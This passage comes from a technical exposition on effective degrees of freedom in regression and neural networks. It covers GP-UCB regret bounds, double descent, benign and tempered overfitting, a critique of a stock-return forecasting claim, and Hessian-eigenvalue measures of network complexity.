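It is never far from γ. Write x = λ_i/α. The logarithm log(1 + x) is at least x/(1 + x), the shrinkage factor, and at most that factor times 1 + log(1 + x). Summing over directions gives

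γ ≤ 2I ≤ γ(1 + log(1 + λ₁/α)),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. In the four-parameter example, where γ is 2.49 and 2I is 7.80, the upper limit is 13.98.

When the eigenvalues fall as a power, the logarithm isn't needed. γ is the rate at which 2I grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Since 2I grows roughly as the 1/p power of that ratio, this rate is about 2I/p, so 2I is about pγ. At τ = 0.01 and p = 2, γ is 15.2 and 2I is 27.3.

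### Regret in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a program chooses one action per round and observes a noisy reward for that action only. Its regret after n rounds is the expected total reward from always taking the best action, minus the expected total reward from the actions it took. To keep regret low, it has to try uncertain actions often enough to find the good ones without wasting too many rounds on bad ones.

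Suppose the expected reward f(x) of action x comes from a Gaussian process with variance at most 1. After each round the program has a posterior mean and a posterior standard deviation s(x) for every action. Under the GP-UCB rule, which Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues analysed in 2010, the program takes the action that maximises the mean plus c·s(x), with the constant c chosen so that the true reward very probably lies within c standard deviations of the mean for every action.

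If the true rewards lie within those limits, the best action's reward is at most its own mean plus c·s. The rule chose the action x with the highest mean plus c·s, so the best action's reward is also at most x's mean plus c·s(x). That is at most f(x) + 2c·s(x), where f(x) is the true reward of x. The regret in one round is therefore at most 2c·s(x), so it can be large only if the chosen action's reward was still uncertain.

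The reading at x adds exactly ½ log(1 + s(x)²/σ²) to the information gain I, where s(x) is the standard deviation just before the reading. Because s(x)² is at most 1, it is at most log(1 + s(x)²/σ²) / log(1 + 1/σ²). The squared standard deviations over all rounds therefore sum to at most 2I/log(1 + 1/σ²).

Finally, the sum of n numbers is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This gives

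regret ≤ 2c√(2nI/log(1 + 1/σ²)).

Each variance in this sum is calculated before the corresponding reading is taken. After all n readings, the variances of the fitted values add up to σ²γ, which is smaller. Using that total would ignore the extra uncertainty in the earlier predictions, which were based on fewer readings.

With k features, the ratios λ_i/α sum to at most n/σ², and the information gain is largest when they are all equal, so I ≤ (k/2) log(1 + n/(kσ²)). For ten features, 1,000 possible actions, σ² = 1 and a 1 per cent chance that the regret bound fails, the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds is 1.29 per round. That is too large to be useful, since the rewards themselves have a standard deviation of about 1. After a million rounds the regret bound falls to 0.18, because the number of rounds has grown a hundredfold while the bound on I has risen only from about 35 to 58.

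With infinitely many features, I grows faster. The program chooses its own inputs, so the eigenvalues μ_i for a fixed distribution no longer determine I, and the bound has to use the largest I that any n actions could give. For Matérn kernels this maximum is of order n^(1/p) up to logarithmic factors, with p = 1 + 2ν/d as before. The regret bound then grows as n^((p+1)/(2p)). For p = 2 this is n^(3/4), so the bound on average regret per round falls as n^(−1/4).

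Work on kernel bandits assumes only that the reward function's parameters have a bounded size, not that the function is a random draw from the prior. The program then needs wider error bars, because its inputs depend on earlier noise. In the standard analysis c grows as √I, which makes the regret bound proportional to √n·I. For p = 2 this bound grows as fast as n, so it does not show that the average regret per round shrinks. Later analyses avoid the problem by raising the penalty ρ with the number of rounds, which keeps γ and I smaller.

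## Can it explain why models with more parameters than data points generalise?

The error rates for kernel ridge regression depend on a well-chosen penalty. Without a penalty, a model with more features than data points can fit every training response exactly, including the noise, and is then called an interpolator. Deep neural networks often predict well after fitting noisy training data perfectly, although a textbook quoted by Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* warns that interpolators are unlikely to predict well.

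### Double descent

Suppose we fit a least-squares regression to n data points and keep adding features. The error on new inputs usually falls at first, because the extra features help the model match the true function. It then rises steeply to a peak near k = n, where k is the number of features. Beyond that point, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest ‖w‖², which is the limit of the ridge estimate as ρ goes to zero. With this choice, the error falls again as k grows, and can reach its lowest value well beyond k = n.

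*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, named this pattern double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), by Marco Loog and colleagues, traces the peak itself to a 1989 paper on learning Boolean functions.

An exact formula exists when the features are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Noise in the responses then raises the expected squared error on new inputs by

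σ²k/(n − k − 1) if k < n − 1, and σ²n/(k − n − 1) if k > n + 1.

Both expressions grow without limit near k = n because some of the non-zero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are almost zero there. To fit the noise along a direction, least squares has to change the parameters in inverse proportion to the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, so the parameters become very large. Adding features beyond n raises the small eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ, so smaller parameters can fit the same noise. But the interpolator in this example recovers only a fraction n/k of the true signal on average, so the second descent doesn't always reach a lower error than the first.

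### Every interpolator has n degrees of freedom

Efron's degrees of freedom can't describe the second descent. An interpolator has ŷ_i = y_i, so each covariance in the definition is the variance of y_i, σ², and the degrees of freedom are exactly n, whether the interpolator varies smoothly between the data points or oscillates wildly.

The formula for γ gives the same answer when k is at least n and the rows of Φ are linearly independent, since γ approaches n as ρ goes to zero. γ also doesn't fall as features are added at a fixed positive ρ. It equals n − ρ·trace((K + ρI)⁻¹), and each new feature adds to K a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which can't increase the trace. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the Hessian-based count Maddox and colleagues use for deep networks therefore can't explain double descent in linear regression.

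The optimism theorem still holds. An interpolator has zero training error and an optimism of 2σ²n/n, so its fixed-input error is 2σ². We can also see this directly, because the interpolator predicts the old response, and a fresh response differs from it by the difference between two independent noise terms, each with variance σ². Every interpolator has this same fixed-input error, so the error can't fall a second time as parameters are added. Curth and colleagues suggest this is one reason statisticians, who often studied fixed-input error, didn't report double descent.

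On new inputs, as Patil and colleagues point out, a good interpolator's excess error can shrink to zero as n grows.

### A count for unseen inputs

Curth and colleagues therefore count parameters at the inputs where the model makes its predictions. Many methods predict a weighted sum of the training responses,

s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + s_n(x)y_n,

where the weights depend on the input x. If the weights don't depend on the responses, the variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. In least squares with k features and k < n, the average of that sum over the training inputs is k/n. So they define the count as

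n × (average over the chosen inputs of Σ s_i(x)²).

For ridge regression at the training inputs, this count is the sum of the squared shrinkage factors, which is never more than γ. For a method that averages the m nearest data points, each of the m weights is 1/m, so the count is n/m. At each training input, an interpolator puts a weight of 1 on that point's own response, so the count is n. At unseen inputs, it can spread the weight over many data points, so the count can be much lower.

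They then re-ran three experiments by Belkin and colleagues on 10,000 training images from MNIST. In all three, the way of adding parameters changes at the peak.

For decision trees, the original experiment first adds leaves to a single tree. Once the tree can't usefully grow any further, the only way to add parameters is to average several fully grown trees. For boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, the experiment adds ten-leaf trees until the training error is about zero, then averages several boosted models. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves or boosting rounds separately from the number of averaged models. The test error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves or boosting rounds, but as the number of averaged models increased, it only decreased. They could move the peak in test error, or remove it, by starting to average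 before the trees were fully grown.

The change is harder to see in the third experiment, a regression on random Fourier features (waves of the input with random frequencies). Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm interpolator is the same as ordinary least squares on n new features, each a combination of the original ones. The regression therefore never fits more than n parameters, and adding raw features only improves the n combinations. These combinations are the principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. When the researchers kept only some of the components, the test error was U-shaped in the number kept and fell as they added surplus features. They could produce several peaks in the error by alternating between adding components and adding surplus features.

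Finally, they plotted the test error against the count at unseen inputs. In all three experiments, the count stopped rising at the peak in test error and then fell, so the points from the second descent moved left and the double descent curves became U-shaped.

The result is clearest for linear regression, where the weights don't depend on the responses. In trees the weights do depend on them, and the count leaves out the extra fitting that comes from searching for good splits. At the training inputs, a tree's count is its number of leaves, which is well below the degrees of freedom that Wang and colleagues measured. Curth and colleagues also left out neural networks, the best-known case of double descent.

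### Matching a model to least squares

Patil and colleagues define a count that works for any prediction method, starting with a reinterpretation of Efron's count. Least squares with d features has an optimism of 2σ²d/n at the training inputs. A method's degrees of freedom in Efron's sense are therefore the d at which least squares would have the same optimism.

They then do the same with new-input optimism, which is the new-input error minus the training error. For least squares on d Gaussian features, when the true function is linear in them, it is

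σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

The first term is how far fitting lowers the training error below σ², and the second is the extra error on new inputs. The formula rises from zero without limit as d goes from 0 to n − 1, so each possible optimism corresponds to exactly one d, which needn't be a whole number.

There are two versions of the count. The emergent count uses the model's optimism on the actual data, so it includes any error that arises because the model can't represent the true function. The intrinsic count uses the optimism of the same method trained on pure noise, so it measures only how readily the method fits noise. For ridge regression, with or without a penalty, the emergent count is never lower than the intrinsic one.

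The table compares the counts for 100 data points and independent standard Gaussian features, with σ² = 1. With more than 100 features, the fit is the smallest-norm interpolator.

| Features | Extra new-input error from noise | Classical count | Count at unseen inputs | Intrinsic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 102 | 50 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 1,000 | 90 |
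| 110 | 11.1 | 100 | 1,111 | 91 |
| 150 | 2.04 | 100 | 204 | 69 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 | 41 |

Beyond the peak, the classical count stays at 100 while the other two fall. The count at unseen inputs tracks the error, but it can far exceed both n and k, which is strange for a number of parameters. The intrinsic count is always below n, but it is at least 38 for any interpolator of this kind, however little harm the fitted noise does, because zero training error alone gives an optimism of at least σ².

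Patil and colleagues' own example also has 100 data points, with between 1 and 300 features. The true function is nonlinear in the features, so adding features improves the approximation. The error on new inputs shows double descent, and the intrinsic count rises up to 100 features and then falls. The model with the lowest error has more than 100 features but a relatively low intrinsic count.

One can estimate the emergent count by subtracting the training error from a cross-validated estimate of the test error. The calculation also requires a value for σ², which is at least as hard to estimate. Patil and colleagues suggest using the test error of the best available model as an estimate of σ².

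### Does the count only restate the test error?

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that these counts are nearly the test error under another name. For the count at unseen inputs, suppose that there is nothing to learn and the responses are independent noise with variance σ². The prediction at a new input is independent of the new response, so the expected squared error is σ²(1 + Σ s_i(x)²). Averaged over the new inputs, this is

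σ²(1 + count/n).

The test error is then linear in the count, so a plot of one against the other can't show two descents. In the table, the count at unseen inputs is 100 times the extra error, up to rounding.

An interpolator has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error, and its emergent count increases with that error. If one interpolator has a lower emergent count than another on the same data, that only means it predicts better.

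The objection is weaker against Curth and colleagues when the data contain a pattern to learn. Two models with the same effective number of parameters at unseen inputs can then have different bias, so the U shapes in their plots were not guaranteed. Their count can also be computed without the responses at the new inputs. In one experiment they used it to choose settings for boosted models that all had zero training error, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

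The same objection applies to Efron's degrees of freedom, since they are the optimism multiplied by n/(2σ²). The count is informative in ridge regression because a separate formula gives γ from the eigenvalues before anyone measures an error. We would need a similar formula for interpolators to explain the second descent.

### Measuring the similarity of features

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that uses only the features. Draw two inputs x and x′ at random and take the angle between their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′). The feature-similarity complexity is

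1 − average of cos²(angle).

In the model that predicts w₁ + w₂ for every response, all feature vectors are identical, so the complexity is 0. For d independent standard Gaussian features, the complexity is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.5 for two features and 0.99 for a hundred. If all feature vectors have the same length, the complexity is one minus the reciprocal of the participation ratio of the eigenvalues μ_i.

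Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and falls as a Gaussian kernel becomes wider. For such kernels it doesn't depend on the sample size, apart from random variation. The penalty doesn't affect it either, because ρ changes the parameters but not the features. They regard this as an advantage because they want to measure the model, which can be flexible even when the function it produces is simple. But a measure that doesn't depend on n, σ² or ρ can't be used to determine how many parameters the data constrain.

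In a neural network, the features change during training. Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector and average the measure over training, weighting each step by how much it lowers the training loss.

They repeated the double descent experiments, this time plotting test error against feature-similarity complexity. The test error of random Fourier features and random forests on MNIST still had a second descent. The second descent disappeared for small neural networks on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, and for boosting on CIFAR, because the measure eventually fell as these models grew. In the original MNIST experiment with networks, the method of setting the initial weights also changed at the peak, so its double descent may be an artefact. The network results are rather rough, since the researchers computed the measure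 from only 20 training images at a time.

Curth and colleagues found no double descent for random Fourier features, while Allerbo and Schön did. They agree about the test error but measure complexity differently. Surplus features increase complexity by Allerbo and Schön's measure, but they lower Curth and colleagues' effective number of parameters because they make predictions less sensitive to noise.

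### Where an interpolator can hide the noise

Bartlett and colleagues explain this for linear regression in terms of the eigenvalues μ_i. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 data points and the features are all independent, five strong ones with variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones with variance 1/10,000 each.

The kernel matrix K is the sum of a strong part and a weak part. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is a sum of 10,000 squares with an average of 1/10,000, so it is close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products that mostly cancel, and is typically about 0.01 in size. The weak part is therefore close to the identity matrix I, and K is roughly K_strong + I. The weak features act as a penalty, so an interpolator on all 10,005 features treats the strong features almost exactly as ridge regression with ρ = 1 would.

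The weak features also absorb the residuals, so the model fits the data exactly. But a new input's weak features are almost perpendicular to those of every training point, so the absorbed noise adds only about (100/10,000)σ² = 0.01σ² to the prediction error. Estimating the five strong directions adds about (5/100)σ² = 0.05σ², as in ordinary least squares.

To extend this to any set of eigenvalues, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions left over after the first j:

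r_j = (Σ_{i>j} μ_i)/μ_{j+1} and R_j = (Σ_{i>j} μ_i)²/Σ_{i>j} μ_i².

R_j is the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues. In the example, r₅ and R₅ are both 10,000. The weak directions act as a penalty if their eigenvalues add up to much more than n times the largest of them, which means that r_j is large compared with n. Let j* be the smallest j for which r_j is at least bn, where b is a constant. If j* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise raises the expected error by an amount between two constant multiples of

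σ²(j*/n + n/R_{j*}).

If j* is a larger fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ². The analysis assumes that the features are combinations of independent variables with thin tails.

Overfitting is benign if j*/n, n/R_{j*} and r₀/n all go to zero as n grows. The last condition keeps the built-in penalty from shrinking the signal too much. Together, these conditions require far more unimportant directions than data points, so interpolation is harmless in this setting only if the model has many more parameters than data points.

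These conditions are hard to meet with a fixed, infinite set of eigenvalues. If μ_i = i^(−a) / (log(i + 1))^β, overfitting is benign only when a = 1 and β > 1, so that the eigenvalues fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are easier to meet with a finite set of features that grows with n. The main eigenvalues can then fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has a small, equal amount of variance. The number of directions must be much larger than n, and the total of the small variances must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

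### The same total, spread differently

Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, connect these ranks to γ. With many features, ridge regression behaves as if its penalty per data point were a larger number κ, the solution of

N(κ) + ρ/κ = n, where N(κ) = Σ μ_i/(μ_i + κ).

The theory of Patil and colleagues shows that γ is then approximately N(κ). This corrects the simpler estimate N(ρ/n), which is accurate when n is large compared with the number of features that matter. An interpolator has ρ = 0, so N(κ) = n. Its shrinkage factors L_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ) always add up to n, but their squares don't. Zhou and colleagues define the overfitting coefficient

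E₀ = n/(n − Σ L_i²).

The coefficient is very large when n directions have factors near 1, and close to 1 when the total of n comes mostly from very many tiny factors.

They prove that the interpolator's test error is at most E₀ times that of ridge regression with the best possible penalty, whatever the true function is. The proof starts from a known approximation in which the test error is the squared bias plus σ², all multiplied by an overfitting coefficient that depends on the penalty. The coefficient is never below 1, and the squared bias is smallest when the penalty is zero. So the best ridge model's error is at least the interpolator's error divided by E₀.

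| Weak features, total variance 1 | Σ L_i² | E₀ | Feature-similarity complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 65.2 | 2.87 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

Both rows have 100 data points and the same five strong features. Fitting the noise raises the error by at most 6 per cent with 10,000 weak features, but can almost triple it with 150. Feature-similarity complexity hardly changes between the rows because it depends mainly on the strong directions.

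The coefficient also has a simple value, E₀ = p, when the eigenvalues fall as i^(−p). In that case N(κ) falls as κ^(−1/p), so Σ L_i(1 − L_i) = N(κ)/p = n/p, which gives Σ L_i² = n(1 − 1/p). For p = 2, the interpolator's test error is at most about twice that of the best ridge model. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the added error neither disappears nor grows without limit.

These results treat the features as if they were Gaussian. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which predictions made this way closely matched kernel regressions on real data. However, the bound only compares interpolation with the best penalty. An E₀ near 1 means that interpolation predicts almost as well as a model fitted with that penalty, but both may predict badly.

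### Double descent without anything to learn

Forecasts of stock market returns show that a second descent can mean little. In 2024, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou reported that these forecasts keep improving as the number of features grows, which they called the virtue of complexity. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, using monthly data from 1927 to 2020. They turned 15 predictors, such as inflation and dividend yields, into 12,000 random Fourier features and fitted them to 12 months of returns at a time.

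The interpolator's test error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of months, then fell as features were added. With 12,000 features it was still about 1 per cent higher than the error from forecasting the average return of the past 12 months. Ridge regression with a huge penalty reproduced that average, and had a lower error than the interpolator at every number of features plotted.

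The effective number of parameters describes the best model well here. The interpolator has 12 effective parameters, one for each month. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the median was 2.5, including one for the intercept. In 48 per cent of months, cross-validation chose the strongest penalty available.

If the features contain no information about returns, the interpolator's excess error comes only from noise. That error falls as features are added, and the forecast approaches the average. As a test, the researchers replaced the predictors with blocks from other dates chosen at random, and repeated this 100 times. The resulting trading strategies had an average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.43, the same as the strategy based on the real predictors.

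This is strong evidence that these features added nothing to a 12-month average, but weaker evidence about stock returns in general. The theory assumes independent errors, which market returns don't have. With 120 months of data and a weak penalty, the forecasts appeared to add something over the full period, though not when cross-validation chose the penalty. Kelly and Malamud have replied to several earlier critiques of the original finding.

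## Does it work for neural networks?

A neural network learns its features as it trains, so it has no fixed matrix Φ and no exact formula for its posterior. MacKay (1992) approximated the posterior around the trained weights with a Gaussian, then counted parameters as in a linear model.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Let E(w) be the minus-log-likelihood of the training data, and suppose training has minimised E(w) + α‖w‖²/2. The second term is a Gaussian prior, which machine-learning software calls weight decay. At the minimum ŵ the slope is zero, so for nearby weights the objective is approximately a constant plus

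½(w − ŵ)ᵀ(C + αI)(w − ŵ),

where C is the Hessian of E at ŵ. This is the minus-log of a Gaussian density with covariance (C + αI)⁻¹, an approximation named after Laplace. The covariance has the same form as S in the linear model, with C in place of ΦᵀΦ/σ². If λ_i now stands for the eigenvalues of C, γ is again the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + α).

For squared error, C has two parts. Write g_i for the gradient of the network's output at input i with respect to the weights, and r_i for the output minus the response. Then

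C = (1/σ²)(Σ g_i g_iᵀ + Σ r_i ∇²f_i),

where ∇²f_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The first sum, the Gauss–Newton part, is ΦᵀΦ for a linear model whose features are the gradients. Antorán and colleagues used that linear model when they estimated γ by sampling. The other sum, the residual curvature, describes how the gradients change as the weights move. It vanishes if the network fits every response exactly.

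Moody found in 1991 that leaving out the residual curvature made the count inaccurate for a small network unless the penalty was large. Many researchers leave it out anyway, because the remaining Gauss–Newton part has no negative eigenvalues.

A classifier provides more than one measurement per data point. With 100 categories, it has 99 free probabilities for each image, so 50,000 images could in principle constrain 4.95 million directions. The limit γ ≤ n therefore applies only to networks with a single output.

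### Finding the eigenvalues

The Hessian of ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, would take up about 480 terabytes. But one can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing it. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, use a technique due to Barak Pearlmutter that computes the exact product with two passes of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. One can also approximate the product by shifting the weights slightly along the vector in both directions, subtracting one gradient from the other and dividing by the distance between the two points.

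The Lanczos algorithm needs only these products. It starts with a random vector of length one, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts the part along the starting vector, and rescales the remainder to length one. It then does the same with the new vector, and so on. After m steps, the computed numbers form an m by m matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate those of the Hessian, and the largest ones usually become accurate first.

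Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the algorithm then returns spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) calls these ghost eigenvalues. To prevent them, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) subtracts from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, which requires keeping every vector in memory.

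Maddox and colleagues ran 100 steps on each of their large networks and used the roughly 100 eigenvalues this gave. They accept that leaving out the rest biases γ downwards, but consider the bias negligible. It may not be, because small eigenvalues can matter when there are millions of them. Their method can't return a γ much above 100, whereas Antorán and colleagues got about 700 for ResNet-18 on the same data set. The two groups trained differently and used different values of α, so the numbers need not agree.

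Stochastic Lanczos quadrature includes the small eigenvalues. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models with low-precision weights, uses it to estimate the whole eigenvalue distribution. If the entries of a random vector v are independent with mean zero and variance 1, then for any function f, the average of vᵀf(C)v over v is the sum of f over all the eigenvalues of C. The small Lanczos matrix gives an approximation to vᵀf(C)v. With f(x) = x/(x + α), the sum is γ.

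### Which α?

If training used weight decay, α can be calculated from it, but the conversion is easy to get wrong. Software usually averages the loss over the n training examples, while α applies to the total loss, so α is n times the weight decay. Maddox and colleagues trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 with a weight decay of 0.0001, which makes α = 5 and the prior variance 1/α = 0.2. They reported a prior variance of about 1,000, which is 5,000 times larger.

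Such a difference can change γ greatly. If a network's i-th eigenvalue were 10,000/i², γ would be about 70 with a prior variance of 0.2 and about 5,000 with a prior variance of 1,000.

The constant α can also change which of two networks looks simpler. Suppose network A has ten eigenvalues of 100, network B has a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1, and all the others are zero. With α = 1, γ is 9.9 for A and 90.9 for B. With α = 100, it is 5.0 for A and 1.0 for B.

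Maximising the evidence would determine α, but it takes much more computation, and studies that compare networks rarely do it. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) avoids choosing α by using the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, the rank is an upper bound on γ for every α. But it counts an eigenvalue of 0.000001 as a whole parameter, which γ was meant to avoid.

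### The experiments of Maddox and colleagues

Maddox and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions stay the same when its weights move in directions with small eigenvalues. They trained a network with 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points on a two-dimensional spiral. They moved the weights a distance of 10, half the length of the weight vector, in a random direction among the 500 with the least curvature. The classifier still labelled every point the same way. A move of 0.1 among the three directions with the most curvature changed its decision boundary substantially.

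The contrast per direction is smaller than those distances suggest. A random move of length 10 spread over 500 directions goes about 0.45 along each, and one of length 0.1 spread over three goes about 0.06 along each. The larger moves were still about eight times as long in each direction, and they had no visible effect. In a network of about 62,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten categories, the weights were moved in all directions except the top 200. More than 99 per cent of both the training and the test images kept their labels. These directions therefore had almost no effect on how the network labelled new images, which the theorem for linear models doesn't guarantee.

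They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at many widths. As the network got wider, the training loss fell to nearly zero, while the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the training loss was low, γ fell along with the test loss, even though the wider networks had more weights. They computed γ from the training images alone.

A harder test varied the width and depth of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Networks with the same number of weights had very different test losses. Wide, shallow ones fitted the training data but had a high γ and a high test loss, while deeper ones had lower values of both.

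The link between γ and test loss doesn't hold for networks that fit the training data poorly. A network too small to learn the task has a high test loss, but its γ is low because the data constrains few directions. The correlations below therefore include only networks with a training loss under 0.1.

| Correlation with test loss | ResNet-18, varying width | Same, 20% of labels wrong | Convolutional, varying width and depth |
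|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Flatness | −0.84 | 0.66 | −0.86 |
| Flatness, adjusted for weight size | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The path-norm is the square root of a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. The flatness measures come from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds test error using a distribution over weights. They depend on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the training error rises by 0.1, and they are larger when less noise is tolerated. The unadjusted version tends to rise with width because the same amount of noise per weight disturbs a larger network more.

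γ easily beats the flatness measures and the raw path-norm, but not the logarithm of the path-norm. Maddox and colleagues report correlations with test loss, test error and the gap between training and test for each of the three sets of networks, and the logarithm is ahead in six of these nine comparisons. They reply that they found it only after an exhaustive search for a version of the path-norm that worked, that it is sensitive to which models one compares, and that it doesn't explain why a network should generalise. That is reasonable, although γ has adjustable settings too.

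High correlations are also easy to get when only the width varies. Beyond the peak, the test loss falls steadily with width, so any quantity that falls steadily with width will correlate with it.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) trained three kinds of network on three image data sets, varying the amount of data, the weight decay, the batch size and the learning rate. The "soft rank" (the same sum of fractions as γ) and the information gain (half the sum of log(1 + λ_i/α)) predicted the gap between training and test error better than the trace or the largest eigenvalue did. All four were computed from the Fisher information matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, and the advantage remained even when only the diagonal was used. This supports saturating each direction's contribution better than a sweep over widths does, but the networks were small, with at most three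 layers.

### Rescaling the weights

Take a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), one training input x = 1, and noise variance 1. If w and a are both 1, the gradient is (1, 1) and the nonzero Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is 2. If w is 10 and a is 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is about 100. With α = 1, γ is 0.67 for the first pair of weights and 0.99 for the second.

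This is a well-known objection to measuring complexity by curvature. Maddox and colleagues concede that γ changes under such a rescaling, and they compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

Weight decay resolves part of the objection. The two settings have different values of γ, but they also have different probabilities under the Gaussian prior, because a² + w² is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Training with weight decay would move the second towards the first. This works less well for networks with normalisation layers, where the scale of some weights is arbitrary. Antorán and colleagues rescaled the prior because of this problem.

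Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that many standard procedures, including weight decay and gradient descent itself, also depend on the parameterisation. Wilson argues that flat solutions that generalise badly are easy to construct, but that flatness usually goes with good generalisation because flatter solutions can be stored in fewer bits, which leads to tighter bounds on test error. This argument supports using γ as a guide to networks that ordinary training finds, but it doesn't make γ meaningful for comparing two architectures whose weights have different natural scales.

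### Negative and vanishing eigenvalues

The full Hessian of a trained network usually has some negative eigenvalues, and the formula for γ doesn't give sensible values for them. Each direction should contribute between 0 and 1 to the sum, but an eigenvalue of −0.9α contributes −9 and one of −2α contributes +2.

At an exact minimum of the penalised loss, no eigenvalue of C can be below −α, but training usually stops elsewhere. Nilsen and colleagues trained two small image classifiers and found that the negative eigenvalues varied a lot from one random initialisation to the next, which suggests that these eigenvalues carry little information about the data. After they corrected the low end of the spectrum so that every eigenvalue of the penalised Hessian was positive, their uncertainty estimates correlated perfectly with estimates from a matrix built from products of loss gradients, which can't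 have negative eigenvalues.

That matrix also has a drawback as a basis for γ. For squared error, each product in it contains the squared residual, so the matrix shrinks to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit to the data, while the Gauss–Newton part doesn't.

Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, examined when negative eigenvalues dominate. In training runs with common optimisers, with and without data augmentation, the spectra were mainly positive. But when an image classifier was trained with AdaHessian, which rescales gradients using an estimate of the curvature, its spectrum changed from mainly positive after epoch 86 to mainly negative after epoch 87 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Its accuracy on a related data set was 49 per cent, within the 43 to 54 per cent that the same architecture reached with other optimisers. Gabdullin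 concludes that Hessian-based predictions of generalisation are unreliable when training alters the gradients as AdaHessian does. He suspects that gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, has the same effect, but couldn't confirm it.

Training for longer causes a different problem. In one run, accuracy on both the training data and the related data set hardly changed between epochs 100 and 450, while all the eigenvalues shrank towards zero. With α fixed, γ would fall as the eigenvalues shrank.

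The networks' confidence could explain this. In a classifier with two categories, each data point's contribution to the Gauss–Newton part contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the factor 90 times smaller but leaves the predicted category the same. A network can therefore have a lower γ because it is more confident rather than because it has found a simpler rule. Comparisons between networks need to control for how long and how confidently each one has fitted the data, and using the same training-loss threshold for all of them does this only roughly.

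### A theorem at the trained weights

Correlations can't show that a low γ causes a small gap between training and test error. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, prove a bound on the gap that depends on a close relative of γ. Their network minimises

(1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + τ‖w‖²/2,

where τ is the penalty per data point. Let G be the average of g_i g_iᵀ over the training points, and let H be the Hessian of the whole objective, including the penalty (not the hat matrix). Their effective dimension is

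D = trace((H⁻¹G)²).

For a linear model, H is G + τI and D is the sum of the squared shrinkage factors. In the example where γ was 2.49, D was 2.07.

The proof bounds how much the prediction at one input changes if we replace the response at that input with a fresh one and retrain. The two trained networks have the same distribution, so the average squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of one prediction. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the variance of the prediction is at most σ² times the average squared length of its gradient with respect to the responses.

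The remaining step is to find that gradient. At the minimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to the weights is zero, and it has to stay zero as a response changes. Differentiating that condition shows that the prediction at input j changes at the rate

g_jᵀH⁻¹g_k/n

as response k changes. The squares of these rates, summed over all j and k, equal D. The average squared change in a prediction is therefore at most 4σ²D/n, with D averaged over the noise.

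If R is the expected training loss, half the mean squared error, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

√(8Rσ²D/n) + 2σ²D/n.

For the linear example with 50 data points and σ² = 1, this bound is 0.48, while the actual gap in the same units is 0.05. The bound also shrinks only as 1/√n when the training loss stays above zero, while the optimism of a linear model with a fixed γ shrinks as 1/n.

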